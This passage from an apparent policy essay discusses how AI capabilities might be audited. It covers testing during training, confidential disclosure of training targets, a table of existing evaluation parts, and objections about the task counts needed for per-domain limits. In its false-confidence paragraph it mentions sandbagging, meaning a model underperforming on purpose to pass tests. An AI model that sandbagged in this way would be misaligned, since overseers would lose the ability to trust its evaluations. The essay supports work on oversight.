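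The tests would have to continue during training, because a model can improve a lot within a single run. DeepSeek R1-Zero's mathematics score rose by 61 points over 8,000 training steps. If the gain had come evenly, each 5 points would have taken about 650 steps. A developer could run the short test on each saved copy of the model and the full test at a few points chosen in advance.

Developers would also tell an auditor which skills their post-training targeted and how much computing power went into each, so that testers could decide where to look. The faster progress that Epoch AI found in 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately tried to improve. Epoch AI did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, which recent reinforcement learning had not focused on, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that test. An auditor who knew that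 a company had bought ten thousand hacking exercises could prepare more cyber tasks before the model was finished.

Companies will resist publishing details of their training data, but they may not have to publish them. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and METR could state publicly whether its conclusions depended on what had been removed. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar arrangement for training data would let an auditor confirm that the test plan matched the training plan without giving competitors the details.

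Several parts of the scheme already exist.

| Part | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| General index | The public ECI and Anthropic's AECI | A version that leaves out hazardous domains |
| Domain terms | Epoch AI's separate indexes for software, mathematics and hacking | A comparable biology index, and a joint fit with the general index |
| Paired comparisons with error bars | Published formulas and free software | Routine use in decisions about releases |
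| Alarms | Thresholds for levels of ability | Agreed limits on domain steps and residuals |
| Tests during training | Developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested early copies | A fixed schedule with the same tasks each time |
| Disclosure of training targets | Confidential access for METR at Anthropic | A regular duty to disclose, for every developer |

### The case that it is impractical

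The strongest objection to setting a limit for each domain is that the measurements would be worst in the domains where people most want limits. Mathematics and programming have plenty of tasks that a computer can grade, but biological weapons have few. Tasks about biological weapons need scarce experts to write them, testers can't publish them, and the most realistic ones need people in a laboratory for weeks. A scheme that worked well for coding but badly for virology would fail to limit the more dangerous capability.

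Measuring each domain separately would also take a great deal of work. Ten domains with 1,570 tasks each would need 15,700 tasks, about 69 times as many as METR's 228. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, and it still had to use an expert's estimate of the time for 29% of its tasks. If four people each spent eight hours on every one of 1,570 tasks, timing a single domain would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work for one person. An index that didn't use human time would avoid this work, but it would lose the unit that is easiest to understand.

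The tasks might be out of date by the time they were ready. METR warns that, because its capacity is limited, it may publish results some time after a model's release or skip the model altogether. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their November update. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only twelve days after Opus 4.8. A regulator who required full tests would delay many harmless models, while one who accepted small tests would have to set limits so wide that they hardly restricted anything.

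Precise tests could also create false confidence. The interval around a score covers chance errors but not sandbagging, weak elicitation or a leaked answer key, so a model could pass a very large test and still exceed the limit. A company might reduce the risk more by spending the same money on safeguards and applying them well before a model reaches a dangerous level.

Much of this objection depends on the number of domains and the size of the change. With three domains, the chance of a false alarm is 14% per release instead of 40%, and detecting a 20-point change in each takes about 100 tasks. Some existing tests are large enough for that. The Virology Capabilities Test, with 322 questions, can reliably detect a change of about 11 points, while Cybench, with 40 challenges, can reliably detect a change only if it is about 31 points or more. A coarse alarm for sudden jumps is therefore feasible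 for skills that a model can show at a computer, though several 15-point gains in a row could still fail to trigger it. The objection still holds for practical laboratory work, because no comparable test exists.
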